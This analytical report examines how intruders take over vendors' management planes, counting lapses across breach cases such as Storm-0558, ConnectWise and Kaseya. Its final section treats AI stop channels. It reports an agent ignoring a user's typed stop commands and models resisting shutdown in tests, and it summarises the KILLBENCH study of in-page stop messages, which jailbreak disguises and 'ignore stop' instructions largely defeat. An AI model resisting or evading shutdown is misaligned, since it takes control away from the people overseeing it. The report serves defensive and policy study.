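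Rose and colleagues describe a version of this design in which any device can join the network but only approved identities can reach its resources. They warn that an intruder on such a network can still map it or flood it with traffic. They argue that a full solution combines identity checks with segmentation and control of the network itself.

Later US guidance also favours using both. In its 2024 advice on zero-trust networks, NSA tells organisations to map their data flows and divide the network into progressively smaller segments. Its January 2026 implementation guidelines follow the US military's model, in which the network is one of seven pillars, alongside users and devices. CISA's 2025 guidance treats microsegmentation as an important part of zero trust. Microsegmentation puts individual machines, or small groups of them, behind their own barriers.

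NIST has also tested the idea in practice. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 example systems that NIST built from commercial products with 24 companies and other collaborators. It lists the results for identity-led designs first, then those for microsegmentation and other network-based designs. An organisation could reasonably follow that order when building its own system, because identity checks can often use products it already has, but the order doesn't imply that it can stop after the identity checks.

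The case for combining network restrictions with identity checks is stronger for a vendor's own management plane than for ordinary staff applications, which were the main focus of Google's approach and the 2022 strategy. Staff use those applications from many places, but few people need to reach the console that commands a fleet of modems, so the vendor gains little by exposing it to the internet. A separate firewall can also keep attackers out when the identity checks inside a product fail, as the Cisco SD-WAN fault showed.

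### The identity provider as a single point of failure

Microsoft (2026) observed in May that attackers were increasingly targeting identities and control planes instead of individual devices. This supports the main objection to zero trust, which runs as follows:

1. A zero-trust system checks every request against the identity provider.
2. The identity provider depends on signing keys, stored credentials and administrators.
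3. Therefore, whoever controls those can pass every check.

A policy engine can use signals from different sources, but in practice those sources are often connected. A company may keep its accounts in Entra ID, use Intune to report on its laptops, and use Entra ID again to control access. A Global Administrator can change all three, so the device check is not independent of the identity check.

The dependence on keys and administrators extends beyond large cloud providers. GCVE (2026), a public register of software vulnerabilities, lists a flaw in ScreenConnect, ConnectWise's remote-support product, that may let someone who holds the server's authentication keys gain elevated access. The register recorded no known exploitation as of March 2026.

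The conclusion follows only for checks that rely on the same identity provider. A forged token doesn't open a firewall that has its own administrators. Three breaches show how far the objection holds.

### Storm-0558: forged tokens

The signing-key theft mentioned earlier let Chinese hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 people in May and June 2023. Their targets included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.

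The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts, investigated the attack and published its report in 2024. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. The company replaced such keys by hand but stopped in 2021 after the process contributed to a major outage, so the key still worked in 2023. A separate fault led Microsoft's email service to also accept it for business and government accounts. Microsoft did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

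The hackers never had to sign in as their victims, so the victims' passwords, security keys and device rules made no difference. This breach supports the objection most strongly of the three. But the stolen key would have opened only consumer accounts if the email service had checked the key's scope properly.

The US State Department discovered the intrusion in June, when an alert its staff had written flagged unusual access to mailboxes. The alert used detailed logs that many Microsoft customers did not have because they cost extra. The alert couldn't prevent the first theft, but it detected the intrusion because it checked what the token holder did, not just whether the token was valid.

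The board concluded that the attack was preventable and that other large cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked.

### Midnight Blizzard: an account outside the rules

In late November 2023, hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service, whom Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, began trying common passwords on accounts in Microsoft's systems. They made only a few attempts on each account and routed them through home internet connections to avoid detection. One password worked on an old test-tenant account that had no multifactor sign-in.

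From there the hackers took over an old test application, a program registered with the identity provider that has its own credentials and permissions. It had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. The hackers used it to create more applications, gave those applications access to mailboxes, and read the email of senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Microsoft detected them on 12 January 2024.

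The hackers found an account that Microsoft's normal sign-in rules did not cover, connected to an application with far more access than a test required. They didn't need to steal a signing key or start with a powerful administrator's account. Supporters of zero trust can fairly say that Microsoft had failed to apply it here, but they could say the same after almost any breach. A large company will always have some forgotten accounts, and a strict rule for new accounts doesn't affect a test program from years ago, so the company also has to search for old tenants and applications and delete them.

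### ConnectWise: a valid credential in the wrong hands

ConnectWise sells software to firms that manage other companies' computers. Its Cloud Backup service, formerly SkyKick, backs up Microsoft 365 data, so it needs access to email, files, Teams chats and directory data in every tenant that installs it.

On 15 October 2026 an intruder used one of the service's credentials to enter those tenants. The Hacker News' *Hackers Use Compromised ConnectWise Credential to Sign In to 173 Microsoft 365* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress confirmed unauthorised sign-ins in 173 of them. The intruder presented a client assertion, a signed statement that a program uses in place of a password, and Microsoft's identity provider issued genuine tokens in return. IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026) explains that the credential was in ConnectWise's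 own tenant and that using it involved no user, device or multifactor prompt.

Six days later, Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX, an open-source system in which AI agents carry out break-ins with little human help. Huntress's own data fits this account. Huntress's *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes a person steering scripted tools.

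The same group had just failed to get in through ordinary accounts. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports that the group guessed passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations and failed more than 151,000 times. Sign-in protections stopped that attack, but they did not cover the backup program's credential.

Microsoft says the group used ARTEX to "reach" more than 2,250 tenants, but not how many it compromised. Huntress counted 173, and the November headline of Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) gives a figure between the two. Huntress probably saw only part of the attack. It recorded the sign-ins over 141 minutes and found that the intruder moved between tenants every few seconds. Over that period, 173 tenants would average one every 49 seconds, while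 2,250 would average one every 3.8 seconds, which fits much better.

In at least one tenant, the intruder did more than read data. A second ConnectWise application made itself a Global Administrator and added new secrets to two other trusted programs, Huntress's own security product and a management tool of a kind that often has access to many clients' tenants. Replacing ConnectWise's credential would not remove those secrets, so each affected customer also had to look for them. IntelFusions' *China-aligned hackers used AI agents in ConnectWise breach* (2026) adds that the group took over several ConnectWise application identities and gained privileged access within three hours in multiple attacks.

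ConnectWise's *Introducing delegated authentication access* (2025) presented Cloud Backup as part of a zero-trust approach, promoting a new sign-in feature by pointing to growing interest in zero trust among businesses worldwide. Better sign-in for people doesn't protect a credential that a program uses on its own, because many of the signals normally used to check a person's sign-in are missing.

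| Signal | Engineer at a PAW | Program with its own credential |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Account and security key | Possession of the credential |
| Device | Known workstation with approved software | Often no check, because the program runs on the vendor's servers |
| Location | Usual site or country | The vendor's usual addresses |
| Behaviour | Usual hours and tasks | Usual pace and types of request |
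| Response to doubt | Ask for a fresh sign-in | Refuse the request or alert a person |

The location check could have caught this intruder, because the backup service normally connected from private addresses inside Microsoft's cloud, while the intruder used an address at an outside hosting company. Customers may not have been able to enforce such a rule themselves. As of 2025, Microsoft's conditional access rules for programs covered applications registered in the customer's own tenant, not those that an outside vendor offered to many tenants.

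### Protecting the keys and service credentials

An identity provider can keep its signing keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign tokens without releasing the key. An intruder who gets into the signing system may still request signatures, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere. In September 2024 Microsoft said it had moved the creation, storage and rotation of its main token-signing keys to such modules. The move addresses the Storm-0558 theft but would not have helped against the other two attacks, which didn't involve forged tokens.

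Rotation, the regular replacement of keys and credentials, limits how long a stolen one works. If a company replaces a key every 90 days and a thief copies it at a random moment, the thief can use it for 45 days on average. The key in the Storm-0558 case was seven years old, so 90-day rotation would have been a large improvement. But Storm-0940 needed less than three hours in several attacks, and even daily rotation would give a thief 12 hours on average. Rotation is therefore useful mainly against old leaks. It also has to be automatic, since Microsoft abandoned it when the manual process caused trouble.

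Emergency rotation can also be disruptive. ConnectWise shut down Cloud Backup on 17 October and finished restoring it on 28 October. Kovar (2026) reports in *ConnectWise CTO* that the outage affected more than 2,300 partner firms. Besides replacing all its service keys, ConnectWise had to wait for Microsoft to register the application again, and partners had to reconnect their customers. ConnectWise also required two-factor sign-in on some test accounts that had lacked it, though it didn't say that the intruder had used them. A vendor that rehearses replacing its credentials should be able to do it with less disruption.

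Short-lived tokens help only if the thief can't obtain new ones. In the ConnectWise attack, the intruder could keep requesting tokens for a customer's tenant until the customer disabled the application there. Tokens already issued could still work for up to 90 minutes. Avoiding long-lived credentials that a thief can copy is more important. Commvault, which also backs up Microsoft 365 data, uses federated credentials for its cloud-hosted applications. The platform that runs each application confirms its identity, so the application needs no stored secret or certificate. An intruder who could run code inside the vendor's service might still obtain tokens, but only while they kept that access.

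Narrowly scoped access limits the damage when these measures fail. A backup service needs to read data every day but to write it only during a restore. The vendor could use a separate identity for each job and activate the write identity only when a customer asks for a restore. Neither identity needs the power to assign administrator roles. Each customer could also have its own credential, as NIST suggests for signing keys, although this achieves little if the vendor stores all the credentials together and a thief can copy them at once.

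None of these measures makes the identity provider safe enough to be the only barrier. If a vendor also keeps its approvers' accounts in a second directory and its command server on a closed management network, an intruder with a forged token still needs a route to the server and a second, unrelated credential.

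## How often breaches came from lapses in these measures

No published survey appears to have measured how often intruders took over a management plane because one of the five protections was missing. The closest figure comes from the *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) by Unit 42, the incident response team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. The report covers more than 750 cases from 2025 and finds that preventable gaps "materially enabled the intrusion" in over 90% of breaches.

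Those gaps go well beyond the five protections and include incomplete monitoring, security tools that cover only some machines, and accounts with too much access. The cases are intrusions of every kind at organisations that had to call for outside help. Palo Alto Networks also sells products meant to close the gaps it describes. Its report discusses attacks through vendors' management infrastructure but doesn't give the number of cases that involved one. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), based on investigations by its security company Mandiant, attributes the "vast majority" of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. That description is too broad to test any one protection, which leaves counting known cases one by one.

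### The counting rule

The count includes a case if an intruder gained the power to act on many machines or customer accounts through a management plane and someone has published at least a partial cause. The Stryker case barely qualifies, because the company confirmed that the intruder used Intune but not how the intruder got in.

The rule leaves out most misuse of remote-management software. For example, The Hacker News' *Rogue ScreenConnect Clients Spread Four-Stage VBScript Chain to Newly Connected Hosts* (2026) describes how, in August 2026, a tech-support scam and a fake refund form led people to install copies of the remote-support product ScreenConnect that connected to the attackers' own servers. The attackers misused the product but did not take over anyone's management plane.

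Each protection then gets one of three marks:

- "Lapsed" means that published evidence shows the protection was missing or badly set, and that a sound version would probably have blocked the intruder's route.
- "Irrelevant" means that the protection would not have closed the route, even if it had been in place.
- "Unknown" means that the published evidence doesn't settle the matter.

The marks apply to whichever organisation ran the management plane that the intruder entered. A fault in a product's code is not a lapse by itself, because none of the five protections repairs code, but leaving a faulty console open to the internet is a lapse in separation. A zero-trust gateway in front of the console would also have prevented that exposure, but the exposure still counts as only one lapse.

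### Software flaws: Kaseya and BeyondTrust

On 2 July 2021 the ransomware group REvil attacked through VSA, a Kaseya product that service providers use to manage their clients' computers. Many providers ran the VSA server themselves and left its web interface open to the internet. REvil exploited flaws that let it skip the sign-in and control these servers, then sent the managed computers a fake update containing ransomware. Kaseya estimated that the attack reached fewer than 60 providers but as many as 1,500 of their clients. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop closed most of its roughly 800 shops because the tills stopped working.

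Dutch security researchers had warned Kaseya in April, and the company was still working on the fixes when REvil struck, so no provider could have patched its server in time. Privileged access workstations and just-in-time rights would not have helped either, because REvil didn't need an administrator's computer or account. Separation probably would have helped, because only technicians needed to reach the web interface. After the attack, Kaseya and CISA advised providers to restrict who could connect to it.

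BeyondTrust sells Remote Support, which lets technicians see and control distant computers. In December 2024 it discovered that an intruder had broken into the cloud version. The intruder had exploited a flaw in another company's software to reach a system in one of BeyondTrust's cloud accounts, and from there stole a key to a second account, which ran Remote Support. The intruder then used the key to reset passwords in customers' copies of the service. BeyondTrust counted 17 affected customers, including the US Treasury, which said the intruder had reached staff computers and unclassified documents. The Treasury blamed a group backed by the Chinese state.

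The flaw alone would not have given the intruder access to those customers. BeyondTrust had divided its systems between two accounts, but a key accessible from the first account gave access to the second. This was a lapse in credential separation. It is less clear whether zero-trust checks would have helped, because BeyondTrust didn't publish where the intruder used the key. A rule accepting the key only from BeyondTrust's own servers would have blocked an intruder using it from elsewhere, but perhaps not one working inside the compromised account.

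### Poisoned updates: SolarWinds and cPGuard

The SolarWinds attackers, from Russia's foreign intelligence service, planted a program on the server that built Orion, the company's network-management software. When the server compiled a new version, the program swapped one source file for a copy containing a backdoor, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the compiled version as usual. It estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed a backdoored version. The White House said in February 2021 that the attackers had gone on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

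SolarWinds never established how the attackers first got in, but it named three possibilities: a flaw in another company's product, a guessed password, or a deceived employee. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later alleged that the attackers had used stolen credentials to join the company's VPN from a device that SolarWinds did not manage. A zero-trust device check would have refused such a connection. But the commission dropped its case in November 2025 before any court tested the allegation, so four of the five protections must still be rated "unknown". Having a second person approve each release would probably not have caught the backdoor, because the source code that a reviewer would have seen was clean.

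cPGuard, a security tool for Linux web servers, had a simpler failure. At 02:06 UTC on 2 November 2026 an attacker used compromised credentials to enter its update system, then sent customers a malicious script in eight successive versions. The script installed a backdoor and collected password hashes and other sensitive files. The Hacker News' *cPGuard Update Channel Hijacked to Backdoor Linux Servers and Collect Password Hashes* (2026) reports that the maker, OPSSHIELD, detected the attack within 12 hours but was still investigating how the attacker had obtained the credentials. eSecurity Planet's *Hackers Poison cPGuard Updates, Compromising Nearly 3,000 Servers* (2026) gives the scale.

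One set of credentials was apparently enough to publish an update without anyone else's approval. OPSSHIELD hasn't confirmed this or said what kind of sign-in the update system required. A stolen password, an infected workstation and a leaked program key would each point to a different lapse.

### The ScreenConnect attacks of autumn 2026

On 11 November 2026 an intruder sent commands through several service providers' cloud-hosted ScreenConnect consoles and installed rogue copies of the software on at least 288 computers at 48 organisations. Otto (2026), in *Rogue remote-access campaign spread through ScreenConnect add-on, researchers say*, reports that the intruder reached about a third of them in the first ten minutes and all within about 90.

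Huntress traced the commands to RMM+, an add-on from an independent developer that lets other programs control ScreenConnect. The add-on bypassed ScreenConnect's accounts, roles and multifactor sign-in, and relied on a single shared key. In two versions that key was blank by default, so a caller could pass the check without supplying a key. Most of the installations that Huntress reviewed looked legitimate, "usually added for a project and left in place".

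That seems to explain the attack, but investigators had not agreed on how the intruder got in. *ConnectWise investigates ScreenConnect breaches after reports of incidents at nearly 50 organizations* (Greig, 2026) reports that, according to a Huntress spokesperson, the evidence pointed to stolen credentials or hijacked technician sessions. Researchers at Blackpoint Cyber, another security company, found that the intruder's toolkit also exploited CVE-2026-84869, a flaw that ConnectWise had patched in September. ConnectWise said it had found no evidence of a flaw in ScreenConnect itself.

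CVE-2026-84869 lets an infected client machine run a file on the computer of a technician who connects to it. This is the known weakness of a "browse-down" arrangement. Between 20 October and 16 November, attackers posing as guests sent 42 providers' servers about 688,000 requests to run a file and waited for technicians to join, according to ThreatRoundup's *688,000 Requests and a 9-Second Takeover* (2026). One technician joined on 12 November, and about nine seconds later the attackers' software was running. The fault is in the technician's program, so updating the server doesn't help. Huntress found technicians using old versions weeks after the fix.

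The table uses the November attack as the case and marks zero trust as lapsed because the add-on accepted commands without checking who sent them. This is the least certain "lapsed" mark in the table, because if the intruder used hijacked sessions, the add-on may have only made the attack easier.

### The count

| Case | Route to the management plane | Separation | Out-of-band network | Privileged workstation | Just-in-time rights and approval | Zero trust |
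|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Poisoned update; first entry not established | Unknown | Irrelevant | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Kaseya, 2021 | Flaw in an exposed console | Lapsed | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Viasat, 2022 | Misconfigured VPN appliance | Lapsed | Irrelevant | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Okta, 2023 | Service account password saved to a personal profile | Unknown | Irrelevant | Lapsed | Irrelevant | Lapsed |
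| Storm-0558, 2023 | Tokens forged with an old signing key | Unknown | Irrelevant | Unknown | Unknown | Lapsed |
| BeyondTrust, 2024 | Software flaw, then a stolen key | Lapsed | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Unknown |
| Stryker, 2026 | Administrator account, according to an unnamed source | Unknown | Irrelevant | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| ConnectWise Cloud Backup, 2026 | Stolen program credential | Unknown | Irrelevant | Unknown | Unknown | Lapsed |
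| ScreenConnect, 2026 | Add-on with a shared key; entry disputed | Unknown | Irrelevant | Unknown | Unknown | Lapsed |
| cPGuard, 2026 | Stolen credentials, then a poisoned update | Unknown | Irrelevant | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total lapsed | | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total irrelevant | | 0 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Total unknown | | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Seven of the ten cases have at least one confirmed lapse. The other three, SolarWinds, Stryker and cPGuard, may have had one too, so the total is between seven and ten. If the doubtful ScreenConnect mark is excluded, the minimum drops to six.

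More than half of the marks, 26 out of 50, are "unknown". Companies often don't disclose these details, and sometimes they can't find them out. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) reports that intruders using a backdoor called BRICKSTORM stayed hidden for 393 days on average, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days. The record of how the intruder got in is therefore often gone before anyone looks for it.

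This affects the just-in-time column most, because victims rarely say whether a stolen account held its powers all the time or whether anyone had to approve its commands. The column has no confirmed lapses, although CISA responded to the Stryker attack by urging companies to adopt second-person approval. Three cases show a limit of just-in-time access. At Kaseya the intruder had no account whose rights could expire, and at Okta and BeyondTrust the stolen credential was of a kind that programs use unattended.

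Out-of-band networks score zero because they were unlikely to keep these intruders out. Mandiant recommends them mainly for recovery, since ransomware groups now attack the backups, identity services and virtualisation consoles that a victim would use to rebuild.

Zero trust has the most confirmed lapses, partly because it is the broadest of the five measures. It covers mistakes as different as a seven-year-old signing key, a backup credential that worked from an outside hosting company, and an add-on with a shared password, and a company could fix any one of these and still make the other two.

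### Whether the protections would have limited the damage

If a trusted supplier's signed update contains a backdoor, installing it gives the attacker a way in, but what the attacker can do next depends partly on the customer's network. The SolarWinds backdoor had to contact its operators over the internet, and an Orion server on a properly closed management network can't make that connection. CISA told a US senator in 2021 that some victims had blocked the backdoor's connections in this way and suffered no further intrusion.

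The cPGuard attacker got around that defence by having the script upload the stolen files to OPSSHIELD's own licensing server, which a customer's firewall would normally have to allow traffic to for the product to work. The script used a compromised account, and the attacker collected the files from the server. OPSSHIELD estimated that the attacker took 32 files, each tied to one customer's server, before the company secured the account.

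Vendors can limit the damage from a poisoned update by releasing it in stages. If OPSSHIELD had offered each new version to 5% of its customers for the first day, an attack that it caught within 12 hours might have reached about 150 servers instead of nearly 3,000. Staging would have done little against the SolarWinds attackers, whose backdoor lay dormant for up to two weeks after installation and went undetected for months. Staging also delays genuine security fixes, which matters for a security tool.

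A cap on how many machines a command can reach might have helped in the ScreenConnect attack, but the result depends heavily on where the provider sets it. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, puts the number of compromised service providers at six or more. Suppose each of six providers' consoles had stopped and asked for approval after sending commands to 10 computers. The intruder would have reached:

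6 providers × 10 computers = 60 computers, instead of 288.

Technicians run scripts much more often than they wipe laptops, so a cap of 10 might halt ordinary work several times a day. A cap of 50 would have allowed 300 computers across the six providers, and the intruder might never have noticed it. The cap would also have had to cover commands sent through the add-on, which bypassed ScreenConnect's other controls.

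Caps and approvals give no protection if the intruder controls the server that enforces them. REvil controlled the VSA server, so it could send its fake update without approval. To stop an attack like that, each managed computer would have to check for itself that any command sent to the whole fleet had been signed with a second key, stored elsewhere. That check would make the management agent more complicated and urgent repairs slower.

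Giving each customer its own key, and storing the keys separately, is a cheaper way to contain an intruder. It might have cut the number of exposed BeyondTrust customers from 17 to one.

### Industry-wide figures

Mandiant's *M-Trends* and Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* describe intrusions in general. Verizon's report analyses more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, using data from almost a hundred contributors, while Mandiant relies on its own investigations. Exploited software flaws were the most common way in, starting 31% of breaches in Verizon's data and 32% of Mandiant's cases. Stolen credentials accounted for 13% in Verizon's data and 9% in Mandiant's, according to SecurityWeek.

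Verizon's figure for credentials was 22% a year earlier. Security Point Break (2026) points out that some of the fall reflects a change of method, because Verizon now separately counts pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win someone's trust. Palo Alto Networks, by contrast, says that identity-based techniques drive 65% of initial access. It probably groups phishing and other deception with stolen passwords, which would explain much of the gap.

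In at least five of the ten cases above, intruders used a stolen key or credential, a much higher share than the 13% and 9% in the industry figures. Verizon and Mandiant record how an intruder first entered an organisation, while the count here covers how the intruder reached the management plane. BeyondTrust's intruder began with a software flaw and would probably appear in their figures under exploited flaws, even though the intruder used a stolen key to get into customers' systems. A vendor that read only the industry figures might focus on patching and neglect the keys an intruder would look for next.

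Organisations do need to put effort into patching. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that they had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited flaws, down from 38% a year earlier. It adds that Verizon's data end in October 2025, before the surge in AI-assisted searches for software flaws. If those searches have made attacks on unpatched products more common, the five protections now cover a smaller share of the problem than the count suggests, because only separation does much to protect a console that has a flaw.

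Third parties played a part in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied, a 60% increase that implies about 30% the year before. This figure covers suppliers of software as well as services, so it does not measure vendor takeovers. Verizon's findings on causes are more useful here. According to the identity company Descope, Verizon traces most of the headline-making incidents to missing multifactor sign-in, poor credential rotation or a lack of least-privilege access. That agrees with the count, but the count also drew its cases from headline-making incidents, so the two are not independent.

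Verizon counts an event as a breach only if it confirms that data was disclosed to an unauthorised person, and it calls an attack that only destroys things an "incident". By that definition, the attack on Viasat's modems would not be a breach unless someone also took data. The best-known breach percentages may therefore leave out attacks in which an intruder uses a management plane to switch machines off.

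### Selection, hindsight and the missing denominator

These ten cases are famous attacks, not a random sample. Four happened in 2026, which probably reflects recent news coverage as much as any change in risk. Two involve ConnectWise's products, and three involve Microsoft's identity or management services. If the cases were random and independent, seven out of ten would be compatible with a true rate from about 35% to 93%. Because they are neither, this range understates the uncertainty.

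The attacks on Cisco's SD-WAN products and an intrusion through SimpleHelp, another remote-management product, also fit the rule, and adding them would change the totals. In the SimpleHelp case, an attacker forged a login token because the server failed to check its signature. *Critical SimpleHelp Vulnerability Exploited For Malware Delivery* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a single contained intrusion and reports Blackpoint Cyber's advice to take SimpleHelp servers off the internet. Both attacks exploited flaws in products that anyone on the internet could reach, so both would count as lapses in separation. The number of cases with a separation lapse would rise from three of ten to five of twelve, and nine of the twelve would have at least one lapse of any kind.

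The evidence also comes largely from the companies involved, and each has an interest in where the blame falls. A vendor would rather blame a customer's settings or another developer's add-on than its own product. Intrusions that nobody has noticed are missing from the evidence, and they may have used methods that are harder to detect.

Hindsight makes lapses easier to find, because once an attack route is public, someone can nearly always name a check that would have blocked it. In the ConnectWise Cloud Backup case, for example, a location check could have caught the intruder, but customers may not have been able to apply one. If this was a lapse, it was one by the companies that designed and ran the service. The case for calling Kaseya a lapse is stronger, because official guidance for network managers to restrict access to management interfaces had existed for years before 2021.

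Most of the cases also have more than one cause. The Kaseya attack required both a software flaw and an exposed console. The Storm-0558 breach required an old key and an email service that accepted it for the wrong accounts. Such breaches can be counted under both lapses and software flaws, so the percentages for the two can add up to more than 100%.

The most serious gap is the number of management planes that no intruder ever took over. Suppose there are 1,000 vendors, that intruders breach ten of them, and that seven of those ten had poor separation. If 700 of the 1,000 vendors have poor separation, the breach rates are:

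7 ÷ 700 = 1% with poor separation, and 3 ÷ 300 = 1% with good separation.

Separation would then have made no difference. If only 200 vendors have poor separation, the same ten breaches give:

7 ÷ 200 = 3.5% with poor separation, and 3 ÷ 800 ≈ 0.4% with good separation.

In this case, poor separation is associated with about nine times the risk. We can't tell from the count which of the two cases is true, because nobody has published how many vendors separate their management planes properly.

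Lapses appear to be common among organisations in general. Palo Alto Networks examined more than 680,000 cloud identities and found that 99% of the users, roles and services had excessive permissions. When nearly everyone has a weakness, finding it at a breached company does little to explain why that company was the victim. Verizon found that only 23% of third-party organisations had fully fixed missing or weak multifactor sign-in on their cloud accounts. For weak passwords and badly set permissions, resolving half of the problems took almost eight months.

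The ScreenConnect attack is a rare case that allows a rough estimate of how often a lapse led to a breach. ConnectWise found about 400 customer environments with RMM+ or a related add-on, and investigators had identified at least six compromised providers, or about 1.5%. The true share may be higher, because Huntress sees only part of the market and not every installation had a blank key. Still, most providers with the add-on seem to have avoided compromise, which suggests that a lapse can go unexploited for a long time.

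### The strongest conclusion the count allows

In at least six of ten well-known takeovers, and probably seven, one of the five protections was missing at a point where it would probably have blocked the intruder. The count can't show how much adopting all five would reduce a vendor's risk.

In five of the seven cases, the intruder relied on a key or credential meant for programs: Okta's service account, Microsoft's signing key, BeyondTrust's infrastructure key, ConnectWise's backup credential and, less certainly, the shared key in RMM+. Only the Stryker attack reportedly began with an administrator's own account. Security keys, workstations and approval rules for administrators would not have made most of those program credentials less useful to a thief. A vendor that has protected its administrators should next list every credential its programs use, remove the ones it no longer needs,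 and limit where each of the others works and how many customers it can reach.

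## What an AI stop channel is, and the argument that it creates a new target

A stop channel is the people, credentials, links and mechanisms through which someone can halt a running AI system. When an engineer signs in to a developer's console and switches off a model, the engineer's account, the console and its connection to the servers are part of the stop channel. A stop channel is a management plane with a single purpose, and an intruder can break into it in the same ways they could break into a console used to wipe laptops.

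Lawmakers in the United States and Britain have proposed laws on emergency shutdowns of AI systems. Critics of the US bill say attackers would end up using the shutdown switch.

### What a stop can act on

Suppose a shop handles complaints with an AI agent, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks with other software. The agent runs on a server the shop rents from a cloud company. It sends each question to a model on the developer's servers and holds credentials for the shop's email and payment services. One morning it starts refunding every order from the past year. People could intervene in five places.

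| What the stop acts on | What happens | Who can do it | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving of the model | The developer's servers stop running the model | Developer | Refunds the agent has already requested |
| User access | The developer suspends the shop's account | Developer | Refunds already requested; the model's work for other customers |
| Agent's credentials | The email and payment services reject the agent | Shop, or the companies that run those services | The agent itself, using any credential the shop forgot |
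| Compute | The agent's server shuts down | Shop or cloud company | Copies of the agent on other servers |
| Power | The building loses electricity | Data-centre operator | Copies in other buildings |

Switching off the model stops the agent from planning another refund, but the payment service will still process those already in its queue. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* makes the same point about financial firms and recommends that they also be able to revoke an agent's credentials, freeze its task queues and block the tools it uses. For the shop, revoking the payment credential is probably the best first step, because it stops new refunds without affecting anyone else. Cutting the power would be the worst option, since every other business in the building would lose service too.

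Since different organisations control these mechanisms, somebody has to work out whom to call. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from a Georgetown University research centre, suggests finding out where the incident comes from, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, and who controls that mechanism. That may be simple when a known customer misuses a model, but stopping an agent that has escaped from a test without its developer noticing may require several broad stops by companies that have never worked together.

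### A system that may interfere

Unlike the laptop in the wipe example, an AI agent may be able to change the administrators' accounts and restart itself on another machine. Some companies let agents manage their cloud accounts, and an agent with those rights could start a new server after someone shuts down the old one. In tests, some models have resisted attempts to shut them down.

A stop can also fail even if the model doesn't resist it. Engineers design large services to survive the loss of a server or a building. As A-Team Insight explains, traffic may move to another region when a data centre goes offline, and copies of a model may restart elsewhere. The software that does this can't distinguish a deliberate halt from a breakdown unless someone has designed it to. A stop channel therefore has to override the system's recovery functions and be out of reach of both the system and outsiders.

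### In-band and external stops

An in-band stop travels through the system it is meant to halt. Typing "stop" into an agent's chat window is usually in-band, because the word reaches the model as text, alongside the original instructions and whatever else the agent has read, and the agent stops only if the model responds by ending the task. An external stop acts on something the model does not control, such as the agent's process (the running program), its credentials or its network connection.

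In early 2026 an agent built on OpenClaw, software that people can run on their own computers, was working on its user's email when the user typed commands telling it to stop. The agent ignored them and halted only when the user ended its process, which the operating system can do without relying on the model. One case can't show how often typed commands fail, but it shows why users need another way to stop an agent. Someone whose agent runs on a provider's servers can't end the process directly and depends on whatever stop button the provider has built.

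External stops work only on systems that people can find. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, interviewed in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, considers a local cutoff technically trivial: "You literally unplug a cable." He thinks a worldwide cutoff would be almost impossible, but that local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far. Another researcher in the article suggests chips that stop working unless they keep receiving a signal (see "False stops and blocked stops").

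### KILLBENCH: stops that an agent reads

If someone else's AI agent is harvesting personal data from a website, the site's owner can block its connection or try to stop it with text on the page. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested the second method with a benchmark called KILLBENCH. They call this method an external kill switch because the website owner has no access to the model or its servers. In this report's terms, it is an in-band stop because the message has to pass through the model.

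The researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests, such as collecting personal details or scanning a site for security flaws. They disguised each request with one of ten known tricks for getting past a model's safety training. They then inserted a stop message into the second page each agent visited and recorded whether the agent halted at once, halted later or finished the task. They tested 13 combinations of model and set-up, including agents that could see images and a model with its safety training removed.

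Some agents refused a request before they reached the message, so the main measure leaves those cases out:

immediate halt rate = share halted at once ÷ (1 − share refused earlier).

If an agent refuses 40 of 100 requests by itself and the message immediately stops 30 of the other 60, the rate is 0.30 ÷ 0.60 = 50%.

A stop message should also leave legitimate agents alone. To check this, the researchers gave 250 ordinary tasks to agents running GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model.

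| Message on the page | Average immediate halt rate, harmful requests | Ordinary tasks completed, GPT-5.2 only |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| Text chosen by trial and error to make the task seem illegitimate | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command to halt | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning citing real statutes | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Computer-optimised string meant to trigger a refusal | 3.7% | 48.4% |

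Stop rates varied widely between models. The best result was 98%, for an agent that could see images and ran Grok 4.3. Across all four messages, agents running Google's Gemma 4 stopped only 8.9% of the time. Anyone who sets up an agent to do harm can quickly add an instruction to ignore stop messages, and with such an instruction in place, even the most effective message stopped agents an average of 16.4% of the time.

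Results on the open web would probably be worse, because the researchers made sure that agents received the message, while an agent there might never load the page that contains it. They ran each combination only once and did not measure whether the harmful tasks would have succeeded. Newer models may also respond differently.

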